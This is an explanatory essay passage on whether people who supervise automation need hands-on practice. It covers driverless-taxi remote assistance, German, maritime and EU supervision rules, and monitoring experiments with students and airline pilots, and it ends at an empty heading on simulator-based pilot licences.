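Engineers might be able to eliminate the human takeover, which both practice by hand and takeover training prepare people for. If a system can get itself to safety whenever something goes wrong, nobody has to take the controls, and it matters much less whether the person in charge ever learned to use them. The blogger behind Macroresilience predicted trouble with second-generation supervisors, but allowed that deskilling "may be just a temporary blip" if fully autonomous systems arrive. Driverless taxis are a good test of this idea because they already carry passengers.

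### What counts as a safe stop

SAE's standard calls the safe state a minimal risk condition, which is roughly the stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not finish its trip. A Level 4 system has to reach it by itself. A Level 3 system may be able to do so in some circumstances, such as when the road has a clear shoulder, but not in others. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, which reproduces the standard's wording, a system that succeeds only some of the time doesn't qualify as Level 4.

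The standard's definition of a minimal risk condition is looser than it looks. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) compares three cars that stop in a traffic lane. One has a snapped driveshaft and another is blocked by a blizzard, so no driver could have done better. The third has hit a deer and lost some of its sensors, and it stops in the lane because it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The standard lets the minimal risk condition vary with the extent of the system's failure, so the third stop may also qualify as one.

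The essay objects that if the term covers whatever the system can still manage, any car that reliably stops somewhere is Level 4, and Level 3 disappears. It proposes judging each stop by what a working system could have done with the same vehicle on the same road. The third car fails that test. The test also seems right for the takeover question, since somebody needs to deal quickly with a car stopped in a live lane.

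### Driverless taxis and their remote staff

The largest set of public figures comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had 3,000 vehicles, which covered more than four million miles and 400,000 rides a week, and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, and each agent covers about 340 miles of driving an hour.

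The agents do not watch the cars. When a car can't proceed, or its software is unsure how to, it sends a request, and an agent replies with advice that the software may use or reject. Waymo told Congress that its remote staff do not drive the cars. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done this only in training. Tesla lets remote staff drive at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which reports what seven American companies told the senator in early 2026.

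Critics doubt that advising and driving are so clearly separate. Waymo says the car is "always in charge" of the driving task, but Koopman points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task doesn't mean doing all of it.

Advice can do harm. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. So remote assistance removes the need for most control skills, but the agent still needs cognitive ones, such as reading a traffic scene correctly through a camera.

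Several companies said their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they can't get a timely answer. This protects against a broken connection but not against a wrong answer that arrives on time.

Steve Waldman suggested that somebody who covers many machines might step in often enough to stay skilled, and Waymo's arrangement fits that idea closely. Whether it works there depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. So outsiders can't tell how much practice the agents get, or how far the companies have removed people from the driving.

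The companies still rely largely on staff who learned to drive. Waymo requires every agent to hold a driving licence, although half work abroad and need only a local one. Motional makes an exception for a few staff who could not get a licence because of a physical disability. They may be the industry's closest example of supervisors who never did the work by hand, but the Senate report has no figures on how well they do.

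### Who may supervise, according to the law

In Germany a driverless vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", who has to be a natural person. Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, quotes the Road Traffic Act, under which a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself into a minimal-risk state and propose manoeuvres to the supervisor.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) of the transport ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, sets the qualifications for supervisors of autonomous vehicles. The ordinance was last amended in May 2026. Supervisors need a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, vehicle, electrical or aerospace engineering, the manufacturer's training on the vehicle, and a valid driving licence for its class. They may use helpers with at least three years' work experience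 in transport or the motor trade. The helpers train with the manufacturer at least once a year and finish with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. Helpers need a licence only if they will drive the vehicle by hand or approve its manoeuvres.

These rules combine requirements from both of the other camps, a hand skill and rehearsed faults. They also treat the safe stop as an interruption. Before the vehicle may leave its minimal-risk state, the supervisor must investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary. If a defect was the cause, the supervisor must drive manually until somebody fixes it. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the operator must clear it from the road at once.

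So German law keeps the human takeover, but mostly without the time pressure, which puts the supervisor in a much better position than a pilot or a Level 3 driver. But a licence shows only that its holder once passed a test, and the ordinance doesn't require supervisors to have driven recently. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, proposes loosening the rules further by letting a company, and not only a person, serve as technical supervisor.

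In 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. Under the code, which is printed in full in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a human master remains responsible for each ship but may work from a remote operations centre ashore if nobody is on board.

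The code does not explicitly require remote operators to have served at sea. It calls for them to be qualified to "a level not less than" that of the 1978 convention on seafarers' training, under which deck officers ordinarily need time at sea to earn a first certificate. A softer clause, which IMO's working group reaffirmed when it finished the text, lets national authorities consider the convention's standards for jobs in remote centres. When operators renew their certificates, authorities may accept remote experience in place of sea service. So a remote operator will probably have been to sea at some point but may never have to go again, which risks skill decay.

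Under the code, operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions, with ample time and information to do so. IMO wants to adopt a binding version in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032, a timetable that several delegations called unrealistic.

The European Union's AI Act is broader and much vaguer. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible, including awareness of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how to check that they can manage when the AI is unavailable. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for most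 of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for many systems.

### Machines with nowhere to stop

A car can nearly always stop, and a stopped car is usually safer than a moving one. An airliner has to land to be safe, and landing may be hours away and needs many of the systems that may have failed. When the autopilot on Flight 447 lost reliable speed readings, it disconnected and left the flying to the crew. Better fallbacks are possible, and BEA's simulation without the pilot's inputs suggests that a system that held the aeroplane steady might have got it through the first minute. But a pilot or an automated system would still have had to land it.

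Ships lie in between, because a ship can stop its engines but will then drift, possibly in a busy channel. IMO's code therefore has designers define the fallback states in advance and assess their risks. Depending on the risks, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Adding a second ship to a remote centre approved for one may also mean reviewing the approval.

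With weapons, stopping can itself be dangerous. An air-defence system that shuts itself down leaves the people under it undefended, and a missile in flight can't stop and wait.

Automated essay marking raises a different difficulty. The program can stop without hurting anyone, since the teacher can mark the essays the next day, but usually nothing triggers the stop. Every automatic fallback depends on the system detecting a problem, and a program that gives a good essay a poor mark without flagging any uncertainty has detected none. Only somebody who can judge an essay will notice the error. An engineer who wants to remove the teacher must first find another way to detect such errors.

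### Rarer failures and total risk

Bainbridge complained that automation leaves people with the hardest cases and the least practice. This complaint applies more strongly as systems improve, because engineers tend to fix the common, well-understood faults first.

A poor supervisor may not matter much if the system hardly ever needs one. The risk is the rate of failures multiplied by the chance that the takeover goes wrong. The invented figures below are for a machine that occasionally needs a takeover and has an accident whenever the takeover fails.

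| System and supervisor | How often it needs a takeover | Takeovers that go wrong | Accidents per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, practised supervisor | Once in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Better system, unpractised supervisor | Once in 100,000 hours | 1 in 2 | 5,000 |
| Excellent system, unpractised supervisor | Once in 1,000,000 hours | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| Excellent system, practised supervisor | Once in 1,000,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 100 |

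The excellent system halves the number of accidents even though its supervisor fails fifty times as often as the old system's did. A supervisor can at worst fail at every takeover, so if practised people fail at one in 100, a system that fails less than one-hundredth as often as the old one is safer with no supervisor than the old system was with a practised one.

The second row is the worrying one because accidents have become five times more common even though failures have become ten times rarer. The system is good enough for people to stop practising but not good enough to work without them. An industry may have to pass through this stage to reach the third row, with no guarantee of getting there.

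The practised supervisor in the last row does worse than the one in the first row because the remaining faults are harder, but still prevents 400 of the 500 accidents that the unpractised one would have had. Lower total risk can therefore justify adopting the excellent system without justifying the neglect of practice. The calculation also treats all accidents as equally bad. If the rare failures caused accidents more than twice as harmful as the routine ones, the third row would lose its advantage over the first.

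Gan and Gan's model also supports this case. In the model, a better automated checker leaves reviewers less able to cope without it, but the organisation with the better checker still lets fewer errors through overall unless the checker is out of action nearly a fifth of the time. Even this overstates the damage, because staff in the model start to retrain when the outage begins, and the gap in detection between the two organisations shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods.

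Averages like these are a good guide only if errors don't bunch together at bad moments. Gan and Gan raise the possibility that errors could be timed to coincide with interruptions, and a single cause, such as a network fault, could also stop many machines at once. If something stopped one in ten of Waymo's February fleet at the same time, each agent on duty would have about four stranded cars to handle.

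## Does controlling a system teach people to monitor it?

Engineers can make takeovers rarer, but as long as some remain, somebody has to notice when the machine goes wrong. Bainbridge's argument implies that people learn to notice by running the process themselves, while advocates of direct training would have them practise monitoring it. In the late 1970s, Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois ran an experiment directly relevant to this disagreement, in which some students learned to steer a system and then had to monitor it, and others did the reverse.

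### Eighteen students and a cursor

*The Internal Model*, a conference paper by Kessel and Wickens from about 1978, describes the task. On a small screen, a cursor followed a target that drifted along a smooth, partly predictable path. In the manual condition, the student steered the cursor with a joystick while the computer pushed it about at random, as gusts push an aeroplane. In the automatic condition, the student watched a simulated autopilot steer. The autopilot responded after a short delay and made small errors, as a person would.

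About five times in each 150-second trial, the computer changed how the cursor responded to steering. Normally, holding the stick to one side mostly set the cursor's speed. After the change, it mostly set the acceleration, so the cursor kept gaining speed and the person steering had to push the other way well in advance to stop it. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change, which returned the cursor to normal. If they didn't notice, it returned to normal after six seconds. The computer made changes only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise the cursor would have jumped visibly.

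The eighteen students, all men, worked in three groups over six days.

| Group | Days 1 to 3 | Days 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Steered first | Steering | Monitoring |
| Monitored first | Monitoring | Steering |
| Monitored throughout | Monitoring | Monitoring |

Each three-day spell began with a training day, when students steered or watched the cursor in both its normal and its changed state and then practised detecting the change. Two test days of fifteen trials followed, with about 75 changes a day. After every trial the students learned how well they had done, and good detection earned them extra pay. The monitors never steered, but they got staged faults, plenty of repetition and feedback, which is most of what advocates of direct training recommend.

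Kessel and Wickens measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which, like the index d′, takes account of false alarms as well as detections. The area is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always tells a change from normal running. They multiplied the area by ten and subtracted the average number of seconds the student took to respond.

For example, a student with an area of 0.95 who took 2.5 seconds would score 9.5 − 2.5 = 7. One with an area of 0.90 who took 3 seconds would score 6. Someone who guessed after five seconds would score 0, and perfect, instant detection would score 10. The formula treats one second of delay as equal to a drop of 0.1 in the area. Kessel and Wickens based that weighting on how much the two measures varied, and they call the units somewhat arbitrary. A second of delay would probably matter more than this to a driver on a motorway.

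### What carried over

During the first three days, the students who steered detected changes faster and more accurately than those who monitored. The gap was about five times as large as in an earlier experiment by the same researchers.

On days four to six, the students who had steered first switched to monitoring and did better than students new to monitoring. Familiarity with the laboratory doesn't seem to explain this, because the group that monitored throughout gained nothing measurable from its first three days. Monitoring first helped very little with steering later. Students who had monitored first were better at detecting changes on their first day of steering than students who had started by steering, but the advantage was gone by the second day. The journal version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens,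 1982), reports the same one-way pattern.

The monitors had three days of staged faults with feedback, yet students who had spent those days steering overtook them. This counts against the view that people can learn supervision just by practising it. But the students who steered were also detecting faults the whole time, so the experiment compares fault practice with and without steering. It doesn't show that routine hand work alone would have helped.

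Past practice at steering didn't fully make up for no longer steering. On days four to six, students who were now steering, after only monitoring before, still did better than monitors who used to steer. So even a supervisor who trained by hand may notice less than someone who is doing the job at that moment.

But the evidence is weak. Each group had only six students. The test statistic for the former steerers' advantage at monitoring was 5.19, and with groups that small it had to exceed 4.96 to be significant, so one student's scores might have changed the result. The students met a change about every 30 seconds, always of the same kind, and they had already seen what it looked like. Real supervisors may wait years for a fault and then get one that nobody has shown them. Pulling the trigger also corrected the change, so the students didn't have to diagnose a fault or recover from it. Kessel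 and Wickens tested them straight after training, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit would have lasted a year.

The conditions favoured transfer in one respect, because the students monitored the same system they had learned to steer, with the same cursor and the same response. A pilot who moves from a light aircraft to an airliner has to transfer the skill between much less similar systems.

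### The internal model

Kessel and Wickens explain the results by the internal model, a person's learned sense of how a system responds. *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977), their earlier report, gives the theory in more detail. In their account, the model includes how much the system normally varies. A person gathers evidence over time that the system does not match the model, and reports a fault once there is enough of it.

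How strange a movement seems depends heavily on how much variation a person expects. Suppose a certain push on the stick normally moves the cursor 10 millimetres in a second. A movement of 13 millimetres will seem very strange to someone whose expectation has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, but someone with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres will hardly notice it, since a miss at least that large happens by chance about a third of the time. Wickens and Kessel think that people who steer have the tighter expectation, because they know what they did with the stick and can compare it with what the cursor did. Someone monitoring an autopilot sees the cursor move but often can't tell whether the autopilot was making a correction or the computer was pushing the cursor.

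If the system feels odd, people at the controls can also try a small movement and see what happens. They get information from the position and motion of their own hand as well as from the screen.

But steering can also hide a fault. Someone who adapts quickly and completely to the changed cursor will keep it on target, so the screen will look normal. The only sign left is that the hand is working differently, and people tend to trust their eyes over their hands when the two conflict. Wickens and Kessel also suggest that if a fault lasts long enough, the person starts to perceive it as normal.

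Kessel and Wickens use the conflict between eye and hand to explain why the advantage of steering was so much smaller in the earlier experiment. The five people in that experiment both steered and monitored, and Kessel and Wickens think the visual habits they picked up while monitoring got in the way when they steered. If so, mixing the two roles early in training might be a bad idea, but that conclusion rests on comparing five people in one experiment with six in another.

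The role of hand feel is doubtful. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, reports that the pair later gave people a joystick with either no resistance or 520 grams of it. The pair expected the loose stick to make detection worse, but it didn't. Hand feel also can't explain the benefit to later monitoring, since monitors don't move the stick. A better clue from the 1982 paper is that monitors who had once steered relied on different perceptual cues from those who never had.

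That clue could support either side. If steering teaches people which visual signs matter, hand practice is useful even for someone who will never steer again. But if researchers could identify those signs, an instructor might point them out to trainees directly. Kessel and Wickens did not test this.

The internal model is also a loose idea. Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, a thesis from the same university, calls it useful but limited. A person's model may have the wrong structure or values, and people see the system only imperfectly. Micalizzi also cites an experiment in which people controlled a system using inaccurate models, though the models changed in an orderly way with practice. So practice at the controls improves a person's model but doesn't guarantee that it is right.

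### When monitors do better

A well-known experiment with professional pilots seems to contradict the Illinois results. In *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977), fifteen pilots landed a simulated airliner in visibility so poor that they had to rely on instruments. The autopilot flew the whole approach, only its sideways or vertical part, or none of it. The researchers also varied the wind and introduced failures in either the sideways or the vertical part. Pilots noticed failures faster in the part the autopilot was handling. Gawron adds that they missed failures only in the part they were flying by hand.

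In a 1981 passage that Gawron quotes, the researcher W. B. Rouse suggested a way to reconcile the two results. Controlling a system helps people detect failures if it provides useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use the cues, but otherwise it just adds work. Following a cursor is simple enough to leave attention to spare, unlike landing blind in a gusting wind. Gawron finds this explanation "eminently plausible".

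Workload is probably not the whole explanation. Ephrath and Curry measured it separately, by timing the pilots' responses to small warning lights, and concluded that the pilot's role affected detection even after allowing for workload. Wickens and Kessel gave their subjects a second task to do with the left hand. The task made detection worse both for people who steered and for people who monitored, but making the task harder had little further effect, and people who steered still responded faster.

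The two experiments also used different kinds of failure. Wickens and Kessel point out that Ephrath's failures pushed the aeroplane off its path without changing how it responded to the controls. The autopilot did not adapt, so the error showed on the instruments, whereas a pilot flying by hand may well have corrected the drift without thinking about it. A change in how the controls respond is much easier to feel than to see, so someone holding them has the advantage. Curry and Ephrath had predicted, as Micalizzi reports, that monitors would be faster if steering took a lot of attention or if the person steering was slow to adapt.

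A recent experiment found both effects. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025), van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues put 20 licensed pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aeroplane. One engine gradually lost power in some flights, and ice slowly built up in others. Each pilot faced each problem once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on.

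The pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the engine failure, whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 spotted it from an engine gauge, compared with seven when flying by hand, so the autopilot seems to have freed them to look at the instruments. The ice affected no gauge. Pilots flying by hand noticed it after 70 seconds on average, against 78 with the autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Eight pilots on autopilot didn't notice the ice until the aeroplane began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. The researchers think those two had been correcting for the ice without realising it.

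Some pilots who were flying by hand tested how the aeroplane would respond by letting go of the controls, which is the kind of experiment Wickens and Kessel had described. The simulator's control column also moved when the autopilot steered. Of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on it during the icing, two did not notice the problem until the stall, compared with six of the other seven. Pilots chose whether to hold the column, so the more attentive pilots may have been the ones who held it. Still, this suggests that designers could give people who monitor a system some of the information they would get from steering it.

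However, all these pilots had learned to fly by hand. Both experiments tested whether it helps to be at the controls when a fault occurs. They provide little evidence on whether supervisors need to have been at the controls during training, which is what matters for people who never do the work by hand. Kessel and Wickens did test this, which is unusual, by moving people from one role to the other.

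### Short spells of manual work

Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist who studied attention, tested monitoring by having people do three tasks at once on a computer. They tracked a target with a joystick, managed the fuel in an aircraft's tanks, and watched engine gauges for readings that went out of range. Automation could take over the gauges, but it sometimes missed a fault, and the person then had to catch it.

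Gawron reports that in one of these experiments, people who watched the gauges without automation caught 70 percent of the engine faults, while people supervising the automation caught fewer than 40 percent. Pilots did better but still caught fewer than 60 percent.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment that helps to explain why. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten minutes. For some people the automation handled the same number each time, either 14 or 9, while for others it alternated between the two. When its reliability was constant, people caught few of the faults it missed, and it made no difference whether it handled 14 or 9. When its reliability varied, they caught more than 80 percent after the first 40 minutes.

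Everyone in that experiment had first practised all three tasks by hand and done well. So they had the skill but had stopped applying it, which is different from losing it or never learning it. The cause seems to be competition for attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that people monitored very efficiently when they had no other task.

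A short return to manual work can help people monitor automation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people supervised an automated system that watched gauges for 40 minutes and missed most of its failures. Some of them then watched the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Over the rest of the experiment, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had no manual spell. Giving the manual spell only to people who had been doing badly worked about as well.

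This supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should take over for a while in each shift. But the benefit appeared within the same experiment, so it may come from renewed attention. Ten minutes can remind people to watch the gauges but could hardly teach a job as complicated as flying an aeroplane. In a later experiment, Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where people looked during 90 minutes with automation. When the automation never failed, people looked at it less and less, but much less so if they had planned manual spells. The more people came to trust the automation, the less they looked at it.

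Automation can also make monitoring harder by changing which other tasks interfere with it. Gawron describes an experiment in which Wickens and Kessel added either mental arithmetic or a second steering task. The arithmetic interfered with detection by people who were monitoring, and the second steering task interfered with detection by people who were steering. In *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, Micalizzi and Wickens (1980) conclude that automation may just move a person's workload from the hands to perception and thought, rather than reduce it. A supervisor who spends the time automation frees on planning or writing reports uses mental capacity that monitoring requires.

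### Finding the cause

These experiments mostly test whether people notice a fault, and experiments on finding the cause are rarer. In van den Eijkel's simulator, all 20 pilots correctly identified the engine failure, but only six named ice as a plausible cause of the other problem. Others suspected a jammed control surface or shifted cargo. All the pilots were experienced and noticed that something was wrong, so being able to fly by hand did not ensure a correct diagnosis.

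Two experiments in *Fault management in supervisory control* (Kerstholt and Passenier, 2000) looked more closely at diagnosis by students on maritime courses. In the first, 39 students had to deal with several disturbances at once, some of which could be false alarms. The false alarms changed how often the students checked the ship's systems and made them take longer to solve the problems. Gawron notes that they dealt with the disturbances one at a time, a kind of tunnel vision that investigators have found in many accidents involving automation.

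In the second experiment, 30 students diagnosed problems with the help of a program. Some had a program that worked out the cause by itself, while others had to enter readings from the affected systems before their program gave advice. Both programs gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic one took more wrong actions. When Kerstholt and Passenier removed the help, the students who had been entering readings approached the problems in a more structured way.

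This is closer to the work of a teacher checking marks or a doctor checking a scan than following a cursor is. The students who did better had done only part of the diagnosis by hand, which fits the narrower claim that people learn through use and feedback. Their approach was more structured, but Gawron doesn't report whether they also solved more problems.

People who notice a failure may still respond to it wrongly. Gawron describes a 1968 experiment in which pilots faced autopilot failures during simulated final approaches. When the autopilot went dead, they missed 39 failures out of 216. When it slowly steered the aeroplane off course, they missed 5, presumably because something visibly moved. Some pilots who did notice a failure blamed the wrong axis of control, switched off the wrong part of the autopilot, or switched off all of it when only part had failed.

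## Airline pilots: skills that fade and licences earned largely in simulators

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly than most other supervisors. Almost every pilot in that research learned to fly by hand. Since 2006, though, some co-pilots have qualified through a course taught largely in simulators, and researchers have begun to compare their flying with that of conventionally trained colleagues.

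### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Research on how pilots' skills fade often starts from an experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971. They trained pilots to a good standard of instrument flying, stopped them from flying, and tested them four months later. The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls well if they had learned these skills thoroughly. But they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks, such as remembering which steps of a procedure remained, doing calculations in their heads and recognising abnormal situations.

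Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist who held an airline pilot's certificate, tested how this affects their skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues expected control skills to last without much practice, but cognitive skills to last only in pilots who kept following what the automation was doing.

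The experiment involved 16 pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s for American airlines and averaged 17,844 flying hours. Each spent about five hours on it, flying arrivals, approaches and go-arounds (abandoning a landing and climbing away) with different amounts of automation. Another 747 pilot, working for the experimenters, sat in the other seat and carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

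All 16 pilots said that in early training they had practised a great deal without an autopilot or a flight director, the cross-bars that show where to point the nose. Only two still practised that way, even occasionally. They still flew fairly well. On the approach without either aid, one pilot strayed from the line to the runway and two from the correct descent path, and they quickly noticed and went around. Speed control was weaker. During the go-around, in one of the two hand-flown conditions, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases. Casner and colleagues describe all this as a degree of rustiness.

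The pilots did much worse when the experimenters took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and follows it, and had them navigate by radio beacons. Seven of the 16 got the missed approach point wrong, which is where a pilot who still can't see the runway must give up the landing. Four of the seven had not set the final course printed on their chart and flew at least two nautical miles to one side. The other three announced the point at least three miles too early or too late. Six pilots then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error.

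The pilots were losing track of where they were and what came next. Four of them read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Forgetting how to use the old equipment doesn't explain the errors, because all but one of the pilots had tuned the beacons correctly.

Finally, Casner and colleagues introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally have announced them.

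| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots almost always noticed the faults, and most worked out the cause of two of the three, but they often still ran into trouble. Seven of the 11 pilots who compared the faulty altimeter with another one still strayed from their altitude. With the airspeed fault, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, as they should have, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two stall warnings before they sorted the problem out, while the rest had between four and 13.

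The set-up was harder than a normal flight in one respect, because a real co-pilot would have spoken up about a wrong altitude. But it was easier in another, because pilots who meet several faults in one session soon expect more, so they may have noticed these faults sooner than they would have after months of uneventful flying.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task, about the flight more generally, or about something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost the habit of following the automation's work, and that their skills had faded as a result. With 16 pilots, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlations may also arise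 because weaker pilots both drift off and make mistakes, for reasons unrelated to automation.

Seven pilots said that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the three faults no better than the others. This is a problem for people who want to train supervisors directly. Casner and colleagues think that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. According to *Pilot training review* (Fletcher, 2017), a survey of research for the British aviation regulator, an earlier experiment by Casner and others supports this explanation. Pilots in that experiment responded less well to abnormal events that surprised them than to the same kind of events in the form familiar from their tests.

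Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss of cognitive skill from poor performance and the pilots' recollections of good training. The more important limit is that all 16 had learned to fly by hand to a high standard. The researchers warn that any future reduction in such training "may invalidate the findings we have presented here". People who cite the experiment as evidence that control skills last without practice tend to leave this out. The pilots kept a skill they had once practised until it was automatic, and the results give no reason to expect the same skill in trainees who never reached that level.

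### How well control skills last

Other researchers have found a greater decline in pilots' manual flying skills. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a mainly short-haul airline in a simulator. They flew an approach with one engine shut down, in a crosswind, without the autopilot, flight director or automatic thrust. Low cloud then hid the runway and forced them to go around.

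Examiners rated 22 percent of the pilots as merely tolerable, meaning not necessarily dangerous but not an example for others to follow. When a second examiner independently rated some of the same flights, the two agreed closely. All of these pilots had just passed a regular licence check.

In Ebbatson's study, the number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the previous month predicted how well they flew, but their total flying hours did not. Some had flown no approaches by hand that month. Pilots with more recent practice held their speed more steadily. After allowing for total hours, the correlation was 0.44, which means recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the remaining differences between pilots. Pilots with long experience of older, less automated airliners tended to move the controls more gently, especially during the go-around, but they did not keep closer to the intended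 path or speed.

German researchers found the same pattern by comparing fleets. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets on an instrument approach. The long-haul pilots, who make two or three landings a month, flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots, who make 16 or 17. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total experience or the time since flight school. In an earlier experiment with 57 Airbus pilots, reported in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues also found an effect of practice and training on approaches flown from basic instruments.

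These results conflict less with Casner's than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying 300 feet from an altitude, so a pilot could be noticeably rusty without making one. Ebbatson also measured how smoothly pilots moved the controls and gave them a harder task.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in Ebbatson's results, because pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand. Pilots told him that their skills decay if they leave the automation on, but that switching it off risks straying outside the airline's limits and adding to their workload. Confident pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, in which case some of the link between practice and skill exists because better pilots practise more. This is less of a problem for the comparison of fleets, since a long-haul pilot can't choose to make 17 landings a month.

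In these experiments, recent practice counted for more than early training by hand, but everyone had the early training. The results therefore show only that a strong foundation doesn't protect a pilot who stops practising, not that beginners can do without one.

### Faults in the simulator and in the air

The third fault in Casner's simulator study resembled the one on Flight 447. Fourteen of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, while the pilot flying Flight 447 kept trying to raise it.

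The simulator pilots were used to faults by then, while the crew of Flight 447 were over the Atlantic at night and had not been trained in high-altitude hand flying, which BEA (2012) listed among the factors behind the accident. Yet even in much easier conditions, fifteen very experienced pilots let a simulated 747 get slow enough to set off the stall warning. The weaknesses of the two copilots may therefore have contributed less to the Flight 447 accident than people often assume.

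BEA made 41 safety recommendations in its final report, covering topics from pilot training to search and rescue. *Expect the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that BEA wanted training to help crews recognise "unusual and unexpected" developments and cope with them safely.

Ebbatson opens his thesis with a less famous accident, which went wrong at a different stage. The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to Nottingham East Midlands airport in fairly good weather decided to fly the approach by hand. They forgot to select the right mode, so the flight director didn't prompt them to descend, and the aeroplane drifted slightly above its path. The crew noticed and understood the mistake, turned the flight director off, and had enough distance left to correct the error. But the flying pilot couldn't hold the aeroplane steady and let the speed fall too far. He had to raise the nose sharply just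 before landing, and the tail hit the runway. British investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and judged his hand flying inadequate.

This crew detected and diagnosed the problem but failed at the recovery, which needed ordinary control skill. Ebbatson also describes a 2008 incident in which a crew succeeded at all three steps. A fault in a flight control computer pushed the nose of an Airbus A330 sharply down during the cruise, and the crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand. Australian investigators praised their handling.

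Totals from many accidents are harder to interpret. According to Fletcher, an American working group of regulators, industry and researchers found a manual flying error in more than 60 percent of the accident reports it reviewed. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, counted 73 accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024 in which airliners went out of control in flight. In 41 of them, or 56 percent, investigators cited poor hand flying, late recognition of what the aeroplane was doing, or wrong control inputs. They cited these problems in 12 of the 18 cases at high altitude.

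That category combines failures to detect a problem with failures to recover from it, so the 56 percent overstates how often poor steering was to blame. Such totals also leave out the many times pilots took over without incident. They rarely separate skills that faded from skills pilots never learned, as when the Flight 447 copilots had not learned to fly by hand at high altitude.

Ordinary training leaves gaps like that. The last step on the traditional route is a course on a particular airliner. Fletcher reports that instructors on that course typically don't teach hand flying, because they assume trainees already know how. Because a jet handles so differently from a light aircraft, some courses now begin with hand flying in the airliner simulator. Otherwise, even a pilot who trained the traditional way can reach the airline without having properly learned to handle a jet.

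### A licence earned largely in simulators

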